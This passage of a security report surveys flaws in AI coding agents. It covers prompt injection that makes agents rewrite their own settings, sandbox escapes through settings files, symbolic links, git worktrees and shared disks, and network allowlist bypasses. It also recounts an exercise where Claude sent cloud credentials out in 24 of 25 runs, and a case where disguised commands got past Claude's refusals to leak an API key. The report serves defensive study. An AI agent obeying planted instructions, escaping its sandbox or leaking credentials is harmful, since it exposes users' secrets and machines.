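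Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could change its own settings without asking, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. The settings were in the user's private folder, outside the project. That location is normally safer because many agents can write only inside the project, but Amp could also write elsewhere. An injected instruction could add commands to Amp's allowlist or register a new MCP server, which started immediately. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days in July 2025.

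Cursor required approval to edit a dotfile, a file whose name starts with a dot and which often holds settings, but not to create one. If a project had no editor settings file yet, an injected instruction could make the agent create one and run code through it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) gives this flaw a score of 7.5 and lists version 1.3.9 as the fix.

Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that Amazon fixed the same type of flaw in version 0.1.42 by 5 August 2025, without issuing a CVE. Nearly a year later, Intezer (2026) reported that text on a web page could again lead Kiro to change its own tool settings without asking.

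An agent can be made to ask before it writes to any file that affects its permissions, but it is hard to list every such file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include a researcher from Embrace The Red, treats Amp's settings as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for any limit to hold. Rehberger found that Copilot could also write to files that define editor tasks and MCP servers, and he warned that one agent could rewrite another's settings when both work in the same project. A list of protected files can therefore be incomplete, as can a list of forbidden command patterns. A settings file also allowed an escape from Claude Code's sandbox (CVE-2026-25725).

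On Windows, Claude Code read an organisation's settings from a folder in a shared location without checking who had created it, so an ordinary user of a shared computer could plant settings that applied to everyone else. GCVE's *Claude Code*, a list of the product's known flaws, records this as CVE-2026-35603, fixed in version 2.1.75.

### What trusting a folder means

Anthropic regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so a user who accepts a folder consents to all of its settings. In its view, code that runs before the user answers crosses that boundary, as in CVE-2025-59536, but code that runs afterwards is intended behavior. By Sergey's account, the company declined the TrustFall report in 2026 on these grounds. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it declined Forever's report on file access.

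A sensible argument for this position is that someone who asks an agent to build and test a stranger's project will run the stranger's code anyway, whatever the settings file contains. A boundary at the moment of consent is also easy to test, because any action before consent is a bug.

TrustFall argues that users don't know what they are accepting. Adversa's researcher, Rony Utevsky, compared Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and the Cursor and Copilot command-line tools. In all four, a project could start its own MCP servers once the user trusted its folder, and the trust dialog defaulted to "yes". Gemini CLI's dialog listed the servers by name, and Cursor's mentioned MCP without listing them. The dialogs in Claude Code and Copilot asked only whether to trust the folder.

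The question in Claude Code's trust dialog referred to files "here", but an MCP server can reach anything the user can. According to Sergey, an earlier version had warned about MCP and let the user continue with the servers off, but version 2.1 removed both. Claude Code also showed a separate warning, with refusal as the default, when a project tried to turn off permission prompts. Anthropic told Adversa that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that the extra warning for one does not mean the other lacks a boundary.

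Anthropic's response to an earlier flaw weakens its position. The first flaw that Check Point reported also involved code that ran after the user had accepted the folder, and Anthropic published an advisory for it and rewrote the dialog. So in 2025 the company accepted that code running after a user's approval could count as a vulnerability if the user was poorly informed. Its later decision is hard to reconcile with that, especially if the newer dialog tells users less.

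Donenfeld and Vanunu accept more of Anthropic's premise than Adversa does, and conclude that developers have to change their habits. They write that "the line between configuration and execution continues to blur", so opening a project with these tools calls for the same caution as running its code. They advise developers to inspect the settings folders first and to review changes to them as carefully as changes to source code. This is sound advice for a company's own repositories, but less realistic for someone who downloads several unfamiliar projects a day. Automated runs may also have nobody present to inspect the settings.

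### Approval fatigue

Both the trust dialog and the permission prompt depend on people reading them. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In its experiment with paid testers, described earlier, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had let through.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans are easier to read and come up less often, so users may give them more attention. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, which would produce a gap even if users gave both equal attention.

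Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

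Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, though it is self-reported. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a secret may leave no trace in the code.

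In the survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives vendors little reason to expect warnings alone to change behaviour.

Even an attentive reader would find some prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a short command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Because the study only covered reports of mishandled files, it doesn't show how often approval goes well.

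*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since users may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore give an agent permissions that the user never deliberately granted.

Automated review also has gaps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests. GitHub's Michael Stepankin, quoted by The Stack, still wants people to monitor an agent's actions carefully. Close monitoring may work for a few consequential decisions, but Anthropic's testers grew less careful as they saw more approval prompts.

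None of these studies measured trust dialogs, which appear once per folder and may get more attention than repeated permission prompts. Sergey expects developers to click through them as well. If so, delaying a dangerous setting until after the dialog protects only the few users who refuse, while ignoring that setting whenever it comes from a repository protects everyone. Check Point says Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-21852 by delaying network requests until the user accepted the folder, but Sergey says Anthropic stopped accepting the address from project settings at all.

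## Escapes from file and process isolation

A sandbox restricts a command only while the command is running, but programs outside the sandbox later open the files the command leaves in the project folder. The harness loads settings, git reads its configuration, the code editor looks for a Python installation, and each new terminal runs the shell's startup files. These programs usually have the user's full access. If a confined command can write a file that makes one of them start a program or change another file, it can affect the host while staying within the sandbox's rules.

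Researchers have found this pattern in several products, so a sandbox can enforce every limit correctly and still fail to protect the machine. The attacker first needs code running inside the sandbox, but a stranger's test suite, a package's installation script or a command that the model runs after a prompt injection is enough.

### Four fixed flaws in Claude Code

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in a public database of advisories, describes a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux. The sandbox protected a project's settings files one at a time and left the folder around them writable. It made the user's personal settings file for the project read-only, but it did not protect the shared settings file if that file was missing when Claude Code started. Code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and put hooks in it, which would run on the host when the user next started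 Claude Code.

An attacker needed malicious code in the sandbox, a project without a shared settings file, and a restart, none of which is unusual. The trust dialog normally wouldn't help at the restart, because the user had already accepted the folder. Cursor's check on dotfiles had the same gap. Bubblewrap protects a file by mounting it read-only, which is awkward when the file doesn't exist yet. This may be why the developers missed the gap.

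The next flaw, CVE-2026-39861, involved symbolic links, which are small files that point to other paths. A program that opens a link opens whatever it points to. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), a sandboxed process could create a link in the project that pointed outside the project. When Claude Code later wrote to a path that ran through the link, it followed the link and changed the outside file without asking the user. Neither the sandboxed command nor Claude Code could have written there alone. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to trigger code in the sandbox by getting hostile text into the model's context.

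Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns developers to find out where a link leads before checking whether its path is allowed. If they check the path first, a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it.

CVE-2026-55607 combined symbolic links with git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. Git normally keeps a repository's data and configuration in a folder called ".git". Claude Code allowed a worktree to be named ".git", so git could mistake an attacker's files for the repository's own data and run a helper program named in them, as in the flaw that Nizry reported. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) explains that an attacker could use the combination to overwrite files in the user's home directory, including a shell startup file, and so run code outside the macOS sandbox.

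The attack worked reliably only if the user cloned a malicious repository containing a prompt injection and ran Claude Code on it. In the flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave its assessment on 29 June 2026. CISA found no sign of exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but it rated the technical impact as total.

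The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-88968, affected only macOS. Claude Code 2.1.251 was the first version without it, according to *Claude Code below 2.1.251* (2026), a post on the developer blog rulestack. *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, a detailed account Jha wrote for CodeAnt AI before the fix was public, almost certainly describes the same flaw, though it gives no CVE number.

By then, Claude Code's Edit tool checked for symbolic links. It worked out where a path led, compared the result with a second lookup, and then looked the path up again when it wrote the file. After the last check, a confined program could change where the path led without changing its text, so the tool would write to a different file from the one the permission check had approved.

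Jha says the attack required the user to be on macOS, run an untrusted repository's commands in the sandbox, and use a mode that automatically approves edits inside the project. The attacker also had to get the model to edit a particular path. The researchers did this with a test suite that failed in a way that made editing that path look like the obvious fix. Anthropic had asked for a realistic trigger like this before it would rate the report, and it then scored the flaw 7.7.

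The team's controls make the finding convincing. Claude Code refused a direct request to edit a file outside the project, and macOS blocked the confined program from writing to it directly. When the team set up the same folders but did not change the path, the outside file stayed intact. In all three runs where the confined program changed the path, Claude Code replaced the outside file and logged no refusals.

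These tests used a script in place of the language model, so they don't show how often a real model would make the edit. Jha also points out that overwriting a file does not by itself run code. In the demonstration, the code ran because a development tool was watching a neighbouring project and reloaded whatever changed there.

| Flaw | What confined code could write | Outside process that acted on it | Boundary crossed | Fix |
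|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25725 (Linux) | A missing settings file, with hooks in it | Claude Code, at its next start | From the project folder to commands on the host | 2.1.2; the advisory doesn't describe the change |
| CVE-2026-39861 | A symbolic link leading out of the project | Claude Code, when it wrote a file | From the project folder to files elsewhere on the host | 2.1.64; the advisory doesn't describe the change |
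| CVE-2026-55607 (macOS) | Links, and files that git took for its own data | Claude Code's worktree handling, git and the user's shell | From the project folder to the home directory, then to commands on the host | 2.1.163 rejects worktrees named ".git" and no longer follows links out of the project when it creates one |
| CVE-2026-88968 (macOS) | A change to where a path inside the project led | Claude Code's Edit tool | From the project folder to files elsewhere on the host | 2.1.251 |

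The details of the worktree fix come from SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55607*, an analysis by a security company.

In three of these flaws, Claude Code followed a path out of the project, and the fix for one did not prevent the next. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) lists dozens of releases after 2.1.64 as vulnerable to the worktree flaw, even though those releases already had the fix for symbolic links. CodeAnt reproduced the redirected edit on version 2.1.217, which had both earlier fixes. Each patch seems to have fixed only one of the pieces of code that follow paths.

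Jha proposes a more general repair, in which a program opens the approved folder once and does all its work through that open folder, so a later change of name makes no difference. Another check just before the write would shorten the time between check and write but not eliminate it. Jha found the same order of steps in Claude Code's Write tool, though the team did not test an attack on it. Jha recommends one safe writing routine for every tool.

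The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worst. Under version 4 of CVSS, all four score 7.7, with identical ratings on every metric. Under version 3.1, the settings and worktree flaws score 8.8, while OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) gives the symbolic link flaw the maximum of 10. The difference comes from two metrics. The link flaw is rated as needing no action by the user and as causing damage beyond the vulnerable component. The other two have the opposite ratings, although they also let confined code affect the host.

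All four attacks relied on a process that ran outside the sandbox with the user's access. If the whole agent, including its hooks and file tools, had run inside a container, the damage would have been limited to the container and the folders shared with it. But developers normally share at least the project folder, and the editor and git on the host still open the files in it.

### Pillar Security's findings in other products

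Pillar Security spent several months testing how the sandboxes of other coding tools interact with the programs around them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor built around an agent. One finding affected three products, so the total is nine if each affected product is counted separately.

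| Product | What went wrong | Response as of 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent could alter a project's Python interpreter, which the editor then ran | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | The sandbox did not recognise git's data under an unusual name | Patched in 3.0.0, CVE pending |
| Cursor | Hooks in the project folder ran outside the sandbox | Patched in 3.0.0 as CVE-2026-48124 |
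| Codex | An allowlist approved a git command by its name, whatever its options | Patched in 0.95.0, CVE pending |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's background service | Listed as fixed, with one advisory |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox blocked listed operations and allowed the rest | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Antigravity | The editor acted on project settings that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

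The Python flaw shows why protecting a list of settings files is not enough. Many Python projects keep their own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, in a folder with the packages they use. An agent has good reasons to write to that folder, such as installing a package. Cursor's Python extension ran the interpreter outside the sandbox to find out what was installed. As a result, a file that the agent was allowed to change ran with the user's full access, without anyone asking to run it.

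In Cursor's git flaw, the sandbox identified git's data folder by its path. Git lets a small file point to a data folder with another name, so the sandbox missed one that was not called ".git", and the editor's git extension then started a helper program named in that folder's configuration. Claude Code's trust dialog had mishandled a similar pointer file in the worktree flaw, CVE-2026-40068. Git has so many ways to move its data and start helper programs that a rule based on file names is likely to miss some.

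In the hook flaw, Cursor ran commands from a ".claude" folder, where Claude Code keeps a project's settings. Cursor's developers therefore had to protect a competitor's settings files as well as their own. Rehberger had warned in 2025 that one agent could rewrite another's settings, but this flaw did not require a second agent to be installed.

Codex had two of the weaknesses. Its allowlist judged a git command that displays past changes to be harmless by its name, but some of its options have side effects. OpenAI patched this and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. RyotaK's bypasses in Claude Code worked on the same principle, so the fault was more in how commands were approved than in the sandbox's limits.

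The Docker finding depended on a background service, not a file. Docker is a program that developers use to run containers, and its background service has wide access to the machine. If a confined agent can send requests to that service, the service can do things on the host that the sandbox forbids the agent to do. Rules about which files an agent can write do not prevent this. Cohen and colleagues note that developers' machines often run other services of this kind, such as build tools and local databases.

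The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products, while Google downgraded its two findings. Pillar's table is less clear, because it lists one advisory for the Docker finding and does not specify which of the three affected products it covers. The four tools also come from only three companies.

Google considered the Antigravity findings hard to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. Claude Code's worktree flaw required similar conditions and got a high severity score. Developers also routinely open unfamiliar repositories, so these conditions alone seem a weak reason to treat a sandbox bypass as minor.

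Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's reach includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". In almost every case, they say, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would act on. Four of the seven findings closely fit that description: three Cursor flaws, involving its interpreter, git and hooks, and Antigravity's handling of project settings. In the Docker case, the outside service acted on a request instead of a file. The other two, Codex's allowlist and Antigravity's permissive sandbox, are older kinds of mistake.

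Pillar sells software that records when a program on the host acts on something an agent wrote, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this problem. But the vendors' fixes support most of its findings, and the four Claude Code flaws came from four reporters outside Pillar's project.

The firm recommends asking for approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start programs on the host. That would help with known file types but would mean more prompts for users who already approve nearly everything. The firm also recommends running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. This looks more dependable, since nobody has to recognise the dangerous file in advance, but it would restrict editor extensions that developers expect to have full access.

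### Virtual machines and shared disks

A virtual machine can put more of these programs inside the boundary. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, because it doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no process on the host could let a command run without restrictions, the way Claude Code's harness can.

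Under this design, Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to reach other programs on the computer. Anthropic says moving the agent loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is reasonable for the code, but both moves put trusted processes back outside the boundary, and the escapes from Claude Code and Cursor had relied on such processes.

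In July 2026, Accomplish AI reported a more direct problem, which it named SharedRoot, in local Cowork sessions on macOS. Its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. According to The Hacker News, the agent used a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw to take control of the virtual machine. It could then read and write files across the Mac with the logged-in user's access, without a permission prompt. Those files could include SSH keys and cloud credentials.

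A flaw in a virtual machine's own kernel should not expose the host, because the attacker still has to break the virtualisation software to reach it. But Cowork had given the virtual machine write access to the Mac's entire disk. Linux inside the virtual machine hid the disk from everyone except root, the administrator account. Once the agent became root, it could reach the host's files without breaking the virtualisation software.

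Sharing the whole disk therefore removes much of the advantage that a virtual machine has over a container, because an attacker who breaks the virtual machine's own kernel can reach the user's files. An attacker with write access can also change the user's shell startup files, as in the worktree flaw, and run commands on the host when the user next opens a terminal.

Anthropic's engineering post describes narrower access: the virtual machine mounts only the user's chosen folder and the ".claude" folder, and nothing else on the host is visible. If Accomplish AI is right, this was true for the ordinary account the agent normally uses, but not for root. The same post lists six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them are enforced from outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an attacker became root. The limit on host files evidently depended on the kernel inside the virtual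 machine.

Oren Yomtov, Accomplish AI's principal security researcher, argues that updating the kernel would not solve the problem because "you're structurally one bug behind, all the time." His team exploited a part of Linux that handles network traffic, where he says flaws that let an ordinary user become root appear regularly. A new flaw may be public before anyone has fixed it, and a fix may exist before it reaches the copy of Linux that Cowork uses. Each new flaw would reopen the route to the host as long as the disk remained shared.

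His argument requires only that a kernel flaw usable against Cowork turns up now and then, which the history of Linux makes likely. Anthropic could make many such flaws unusable by giving the agent fewer kernel features, which Accomplish AI also recommends. The stronger remedy is to share only the folders that the user has connected. An attacker who used any kernel flaw to become root would then gain little on the host. A read-only disk would be a weaker remedy, since it would stop the agent from changing files but still let it read the user's keys.

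The demonstration shows that the agent could cross the boundary when researchers set out to make it do so, but not how often a prompt injection in a document would have the same result. The figure of about 500,000 affected users is Accomplish AI's own. In one place, The Hacker News calls the flaw patched, but it also says that Anthropic closed the report as informative and issued no fix. The latest version of Cowork runs sessions in the cloud by default, away from the user's disk, but people who chose local sessions were still exposed when the article appeared.

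Another July report concerned Cowork on Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how the security firm Armadin combined two weaknesses. One let a program on the computer run commands in the virtual machine as root, and the other let it remove the limits on which servers those commands could contact. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

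Armadin's attack chain starts on the host and goes into the virtual machine, although it was headlined as an escape. It breaks the restrictions on commands inside the virtual machine but, unlike SharedRoot, does not let a hijacked agent reach the user's computer. An attacker who can run programs as the user can usually read that user's files anyway. The virtual machine mainly gives the attacker somewhere to hide, because a company's security software cannot monitor activity inside it, as Anthropic acknowledges. The chain is therefore more relevant to a firm trying to detect an intruder than to a user worried about prompt injection.

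A related Cowork flaw on macOS did get a CVE, even though exploiting it also required running code on the host. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* explains that the app checked whether the virtual machine's disk image existed and had the right version marker, but not whether someone had altered its contents. A program running as the user could change the image so that its own code ran each time the virtual machine started. Like Claude Code with the planted settings file, the app trusted a file that a less trusted program could write.

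Anthropic concluded from building these products that the weakest layer is usually the one a company has built itself, while widely used isolation software holds up well. The Claude Code flaws fit this pattern. In Jha's tests, Seatbelt blocked the forbidden write every time, but Claude Code's own file tool made it instead. SharedRoot is a less clear example because it relied on a flaw in Linux, which is also widely used. Still, Cowork's file-sharing setup is what turned a fault inside the virtual machine into access to the Mac.

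Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, had a comparable flaw in its trusted process. Like Anthropic's hosted sessions, it keeps real credentials out of the virtual machine and uses a proxy to log in to services, but Docker's proxy runs on the user's own computer. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found that the proxy did not properly enforce the destinations a developer had approved. If a third-party agent kit (a packaged configuration for an agent) changed after approval, the proxy could send credentials to a new destination without new approval from the developer. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026, by making the proxy enforce the approved destinations. An attacker could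 have obtained the keys without escaping from the virtual machine, because the proxy that held them ran outside it.

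## Failures of network restrictions

A sandbox that stops a coding agent from changing anything outside the project can still let it leak secrets. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read stored credentials by default, so an attacker who controls such a command needs only one way to send a key out. Once the key has been sent, the developer can cancel it but can't retrieve the copy.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled exercise in which a researcher emailed one of the company's employees a prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but it included an instruction for Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

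All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such prompts succeed in general. It does show that the defences built around the model can miss them, because those defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, either a network restriction to block the request or a file restriction to keep the credentials out of reach.

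### How the proxy enforces an allowlist

In Claude Code, the operating system blocks a sandboxed command from connecting to the network directly, so its traffic has to go through the proxy on the host machine. An entry on the proxy's allowlist can be a single host or a wildcard that covers every host under a domain.

When a command tries to connect to a host that is not on the list of allowed hosts, the user can refuse, allow the host once or add it to the list permanently, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The list therefore tends to grow. Administrators can instead fix the list for a whole organisation, and the proxy then blocks all other hosts without prompting the user.

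The sandbox also has an auto-allow mode, in which sandboxed commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* justifies this by saying that the sandbox boundary contains the commands. This is reasonable if the boundary works, but if its network restrictions fail, a command can read a secret and send it out over the network without the user seeing a prompt.

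### An empty list that allowed everything

The strictest policy a user could write was an empty allowlist, which Anthropic documented as meaning no network access. In the first releases of the sandbox, an empty allowlist instead gave commands unrestricted access (CVE-2025-66479).

The mistake was in sandbox-runtime, the open-source library on which Claude Code's sandbox is built. The code skipped the filtering proxy when the list of permitted domains was empty, since there were no domains to let through. But it used the same check to decide whether to restrict the network at all, so an empty list also turned off the restriction.

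| Network policy | Intended result | Result before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No network settings | Unrestricted access | Unrestricted access |
| An empty allowlist | No access | Unrestricted access |
| One permitted domain | Access to that domain only | Access to that domain only |

The fix separated the restriction from the proxy, so that any network settings now turn on the restriction, but the proxy starts only if there are domains to let through. The flaw affected both macOS and Linux because the shared code made the wrong decision before applying Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. As a result, neither was configured to restrict the network.

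The flaw was in Claude Code for 37 days, from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until an update fixed it on 26 November. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits a GitHub user called bendrucker with the report. Security researcher Aonan Guan found the flaw independently and reported it a few days later, with a demonstration on Claude Code. Two people found it within about a month of the release, which suggests that it wasn't hard to find. An automated test that set an empty list and tried to open a website would have caught it.

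INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 1.8. An attacker first had to run code in the sandbox of someone who used this setting, but the four escapes from Claude Code's file isolation also required code in the sandbox, and they scored 7.7 under the same version of CVSS. Those escapes could change files on the host, whereas this flaw only opened the network, but 1.8 still seems too low for a setting that people chose to stop secrets from leaking.

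### One host name, two readings

The second flaw that Guan reported affected users who had permitted some domains. It involved SOCKS5, a protocol that lets programs connect through a proxy. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes how a program in the sandbox could put a null byte in the host name it requested. Many operating system functions treat a null byte, a character with the value zero, as the end of a piece of text.

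The proxy's filter read the whole name, found a permitted domain at the end and approved the connection. The operating system stopped reading at the null byte and connected to the host named before it, which could belong to an attacker. In Guan's example, the policy used a wildcard to permit every host under one domain. A list of exact host names may not have been vulnerable, because the altered name would probably not have matched any entry.

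Here the program interpreted the policy correctly, unlike with the empty list, but it checked a different destination from the one it connected to. RyotaK's bypasses of command approval had a similar cause, since the filter and the shell interpreted the same command differently. A proxy can avoid the problem by rejecting host names that contain invalid characters.

Guan and Anthropic disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Guan says every version from the sandbox's release on 20 October 2025 through 2.1.89 was vulnerable, and that 2.1.90, released in April 2026, was the first safe one. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it fixed the flaw in a public change to the library on 27 March and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. They therefore disagree only about 2.1.88 and 2.1.89. On either account, the flaw lasted more than five months and is fixed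 in 2.1.90 and later. Guan also objects that Anthropic didn't tell Claude Code users about either flaw.

An attacker would still have needed a way to run code in the sandbox. Guan suggested prompt injection, including a method he had used against coding agents in automated build systems. A filter that fails this way gives the user no warning, because the proxy treats the connection as approved.

Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, runs outside the sandbox and has its own check for trusted domains. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) explains that the check compared only the start of the address, so an attacker's domain could pass if it began with the same characters as a trusted one. Claude Code could then contact the attacker's server without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* lists version 1.0.111 as the fix. An earlier flaw in Anthropic's filesystem MCP server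 came from the same mistake with folder paths.

### Leaks through permitted channels

Data can also leak when every check works as designed. CVE-2025-55284 is an early example, from before Claude Code had a network sandbox. Claude Code ran commands on an allowlist without a permission prompt, and that list included several network diagnostic tools.

These tools use the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate domain names into network addresses. A lookup for a name under an attacker's domain eventually reaches a server that the attacker runs. If the name contains part of a secret, the attacker can read that part in the server's log, even if no connection follows. Rehberger planted instructions in a source file and used this method to leak an API key from a project.

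He found the list of approved commands in Claude Code's program file and asked Claude which of them an attacker could misuse. Claude picked out the diagnostic tools. It refused his first attempts to read the key and refused to contact domains known for security testing, but it complied once he disguised what the command was reading and used an ordinary domain. The model's refusals therefore depended on recognising familiar signs of an attack, which a real attacker would avoid.

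Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025. Anthropic rated it 7.1 and fixed it in version 1.0.4 by 6 June. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". It adds that Anthropic later forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update, so the flaw should no longer affect anyone.

A network sandbox has to account for DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents send all outgoing TCP traffic, including web requests and SSH, through a proxy on the host and block other protocols by default. DNS lookups normally use UDP, so this should stop a sandboxed command from sending a lookup directly to an outside server.

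PromptArmor, a firm that sells monitoring of AI products, found that files could be sent out of Claude Cowork through a permitted network channel. Its report, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, appeared in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that could reach only a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork needed it to work.

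In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file disguised as instructions for analysing them. The file contained a hidden prompt injection that led Claude to upload the largest document it could find to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's API key. The document, which included financial figures and partial social security numbers, ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account without Cowork ever asking the user for approval.

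The researchers used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this test. In a different scenario, they used the same route to get Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting prompt injection, to leak customer records. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts either test took. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the attack "a creative workaround". Rehberger had earlier reported the same weakness in the Claude.ai chat product, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

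Anthropic has since fixed the leak in Cowork. Its May 2026 engineering post describes the new design and the same attack, without naming PromptArmor. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. Armadin later showed that an attacker already on the host could remove Cowork's network limits.

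Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly" in this attack, but in the same post it identifies the custom proxy as the part that failed. Both descriptions are fair, because the proxy enforced its policy exactly but the policy was too coarse. It allowed any use of a domain that Cowork needed to use with only one account. Anthropic had been warning Claude Code's users about broad domains since October 2025, and its own API was such a domain. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a grant of every function that the domain offers.

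### What an allowlist can guarantee

An allowlist limits sandboxed commands to approved servers if the operating system blocks every other route and the proxy reads host names correctly. This limit would have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, however convincing the prompt was, as long as the outside address wasn't on the list. It also leaves only a few services through which data could get out, and a person can review them.

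Claude Code's proxy can't fully provide even this guarantee, because it checks only the stated destination. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy the name of a permitted site, then uses the encrypted request to ask for a different site on the same machines. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and said in May 2026 that it was developing stronger checks on encrypted traffic. Organisations can connect their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, though that proxy then has access to every password and token in it.

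An allowlist of host names also can't control who receives the data. A developer's repository and an attacker's repository can both be on github.com, so a rule that permits one permits the other. Anthropic could close the gap for its own API because it issues the token for each session. Other services need their own controls, such as the git proxy in Anthropic's hosted sessions. Developers would need something similar for each package registry and cloud storage service that accepts uploads from anyone.

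A short allowlist may also mislead users about where data can go, because traffic from hooks, local MCP servers and exempted commands does not pass through the proxy.

Users can make a leak less damaging by limiting what the agent can read. In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a credentials folder applies to both the file-reading tool and sandboxed commands. Such a rule can't protect source code, which the agent has to read to do its work. A company whose main secret is its source code has to depend on the network restriction, and on how little data a stranger can receive through each permitted service.

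## Controlled tests of prompt injection against coding agents

Many of the attacks described so far start with a prompt injection, but advisories rarely include an estimate of how often a model would follow the planted text. Researchers measure this in controlled tests. Published attack success rates for coding tools range from 0% to more than 80%, largely because the tests use different models, permissions and attacks.

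### How a test works

The tester gives a coding agent an ordinary task, such as fixing a failing test, and plants text somewhere the agent will probably read while working on it. The text is meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as send a key to an outside server. The key is fake, and the tester controls the server.

The tester also has to decide whether an attack counts as successful when the model requests the harmful command, when the harness runs it, or when the attacker receives the key. If a sandbox blocks the connection, the attack succeeds by the first two measures and fails by the third. A test that records only the model's requests therefore does not measure whether the sandbox works.

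A model can respond differently to the same text, so testers repeat runs to estimate how often an attack succeeds. They also choose between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks use the same texts on every product, which makes products easy to compare. In an adaptive attack, a person or program checks which texts fail and rewrites them, as a determined criminal would.

### Where attackers can plant text

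An attacker can use almost anything the agent reads. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, survey the possibilities, and Liu and colleagues give examples from real products:

- Repository files include source code, documentation and package manifests, which list the other software a project needs. In the editor Windsurf, even a file's name could carry instructions, because the program added it to the prompt (CVE-2025-36730).
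- Rule files tell an agent which conventions to follow. Developers often download them from strangers, and the agent treats them as guidance it ought to obey.
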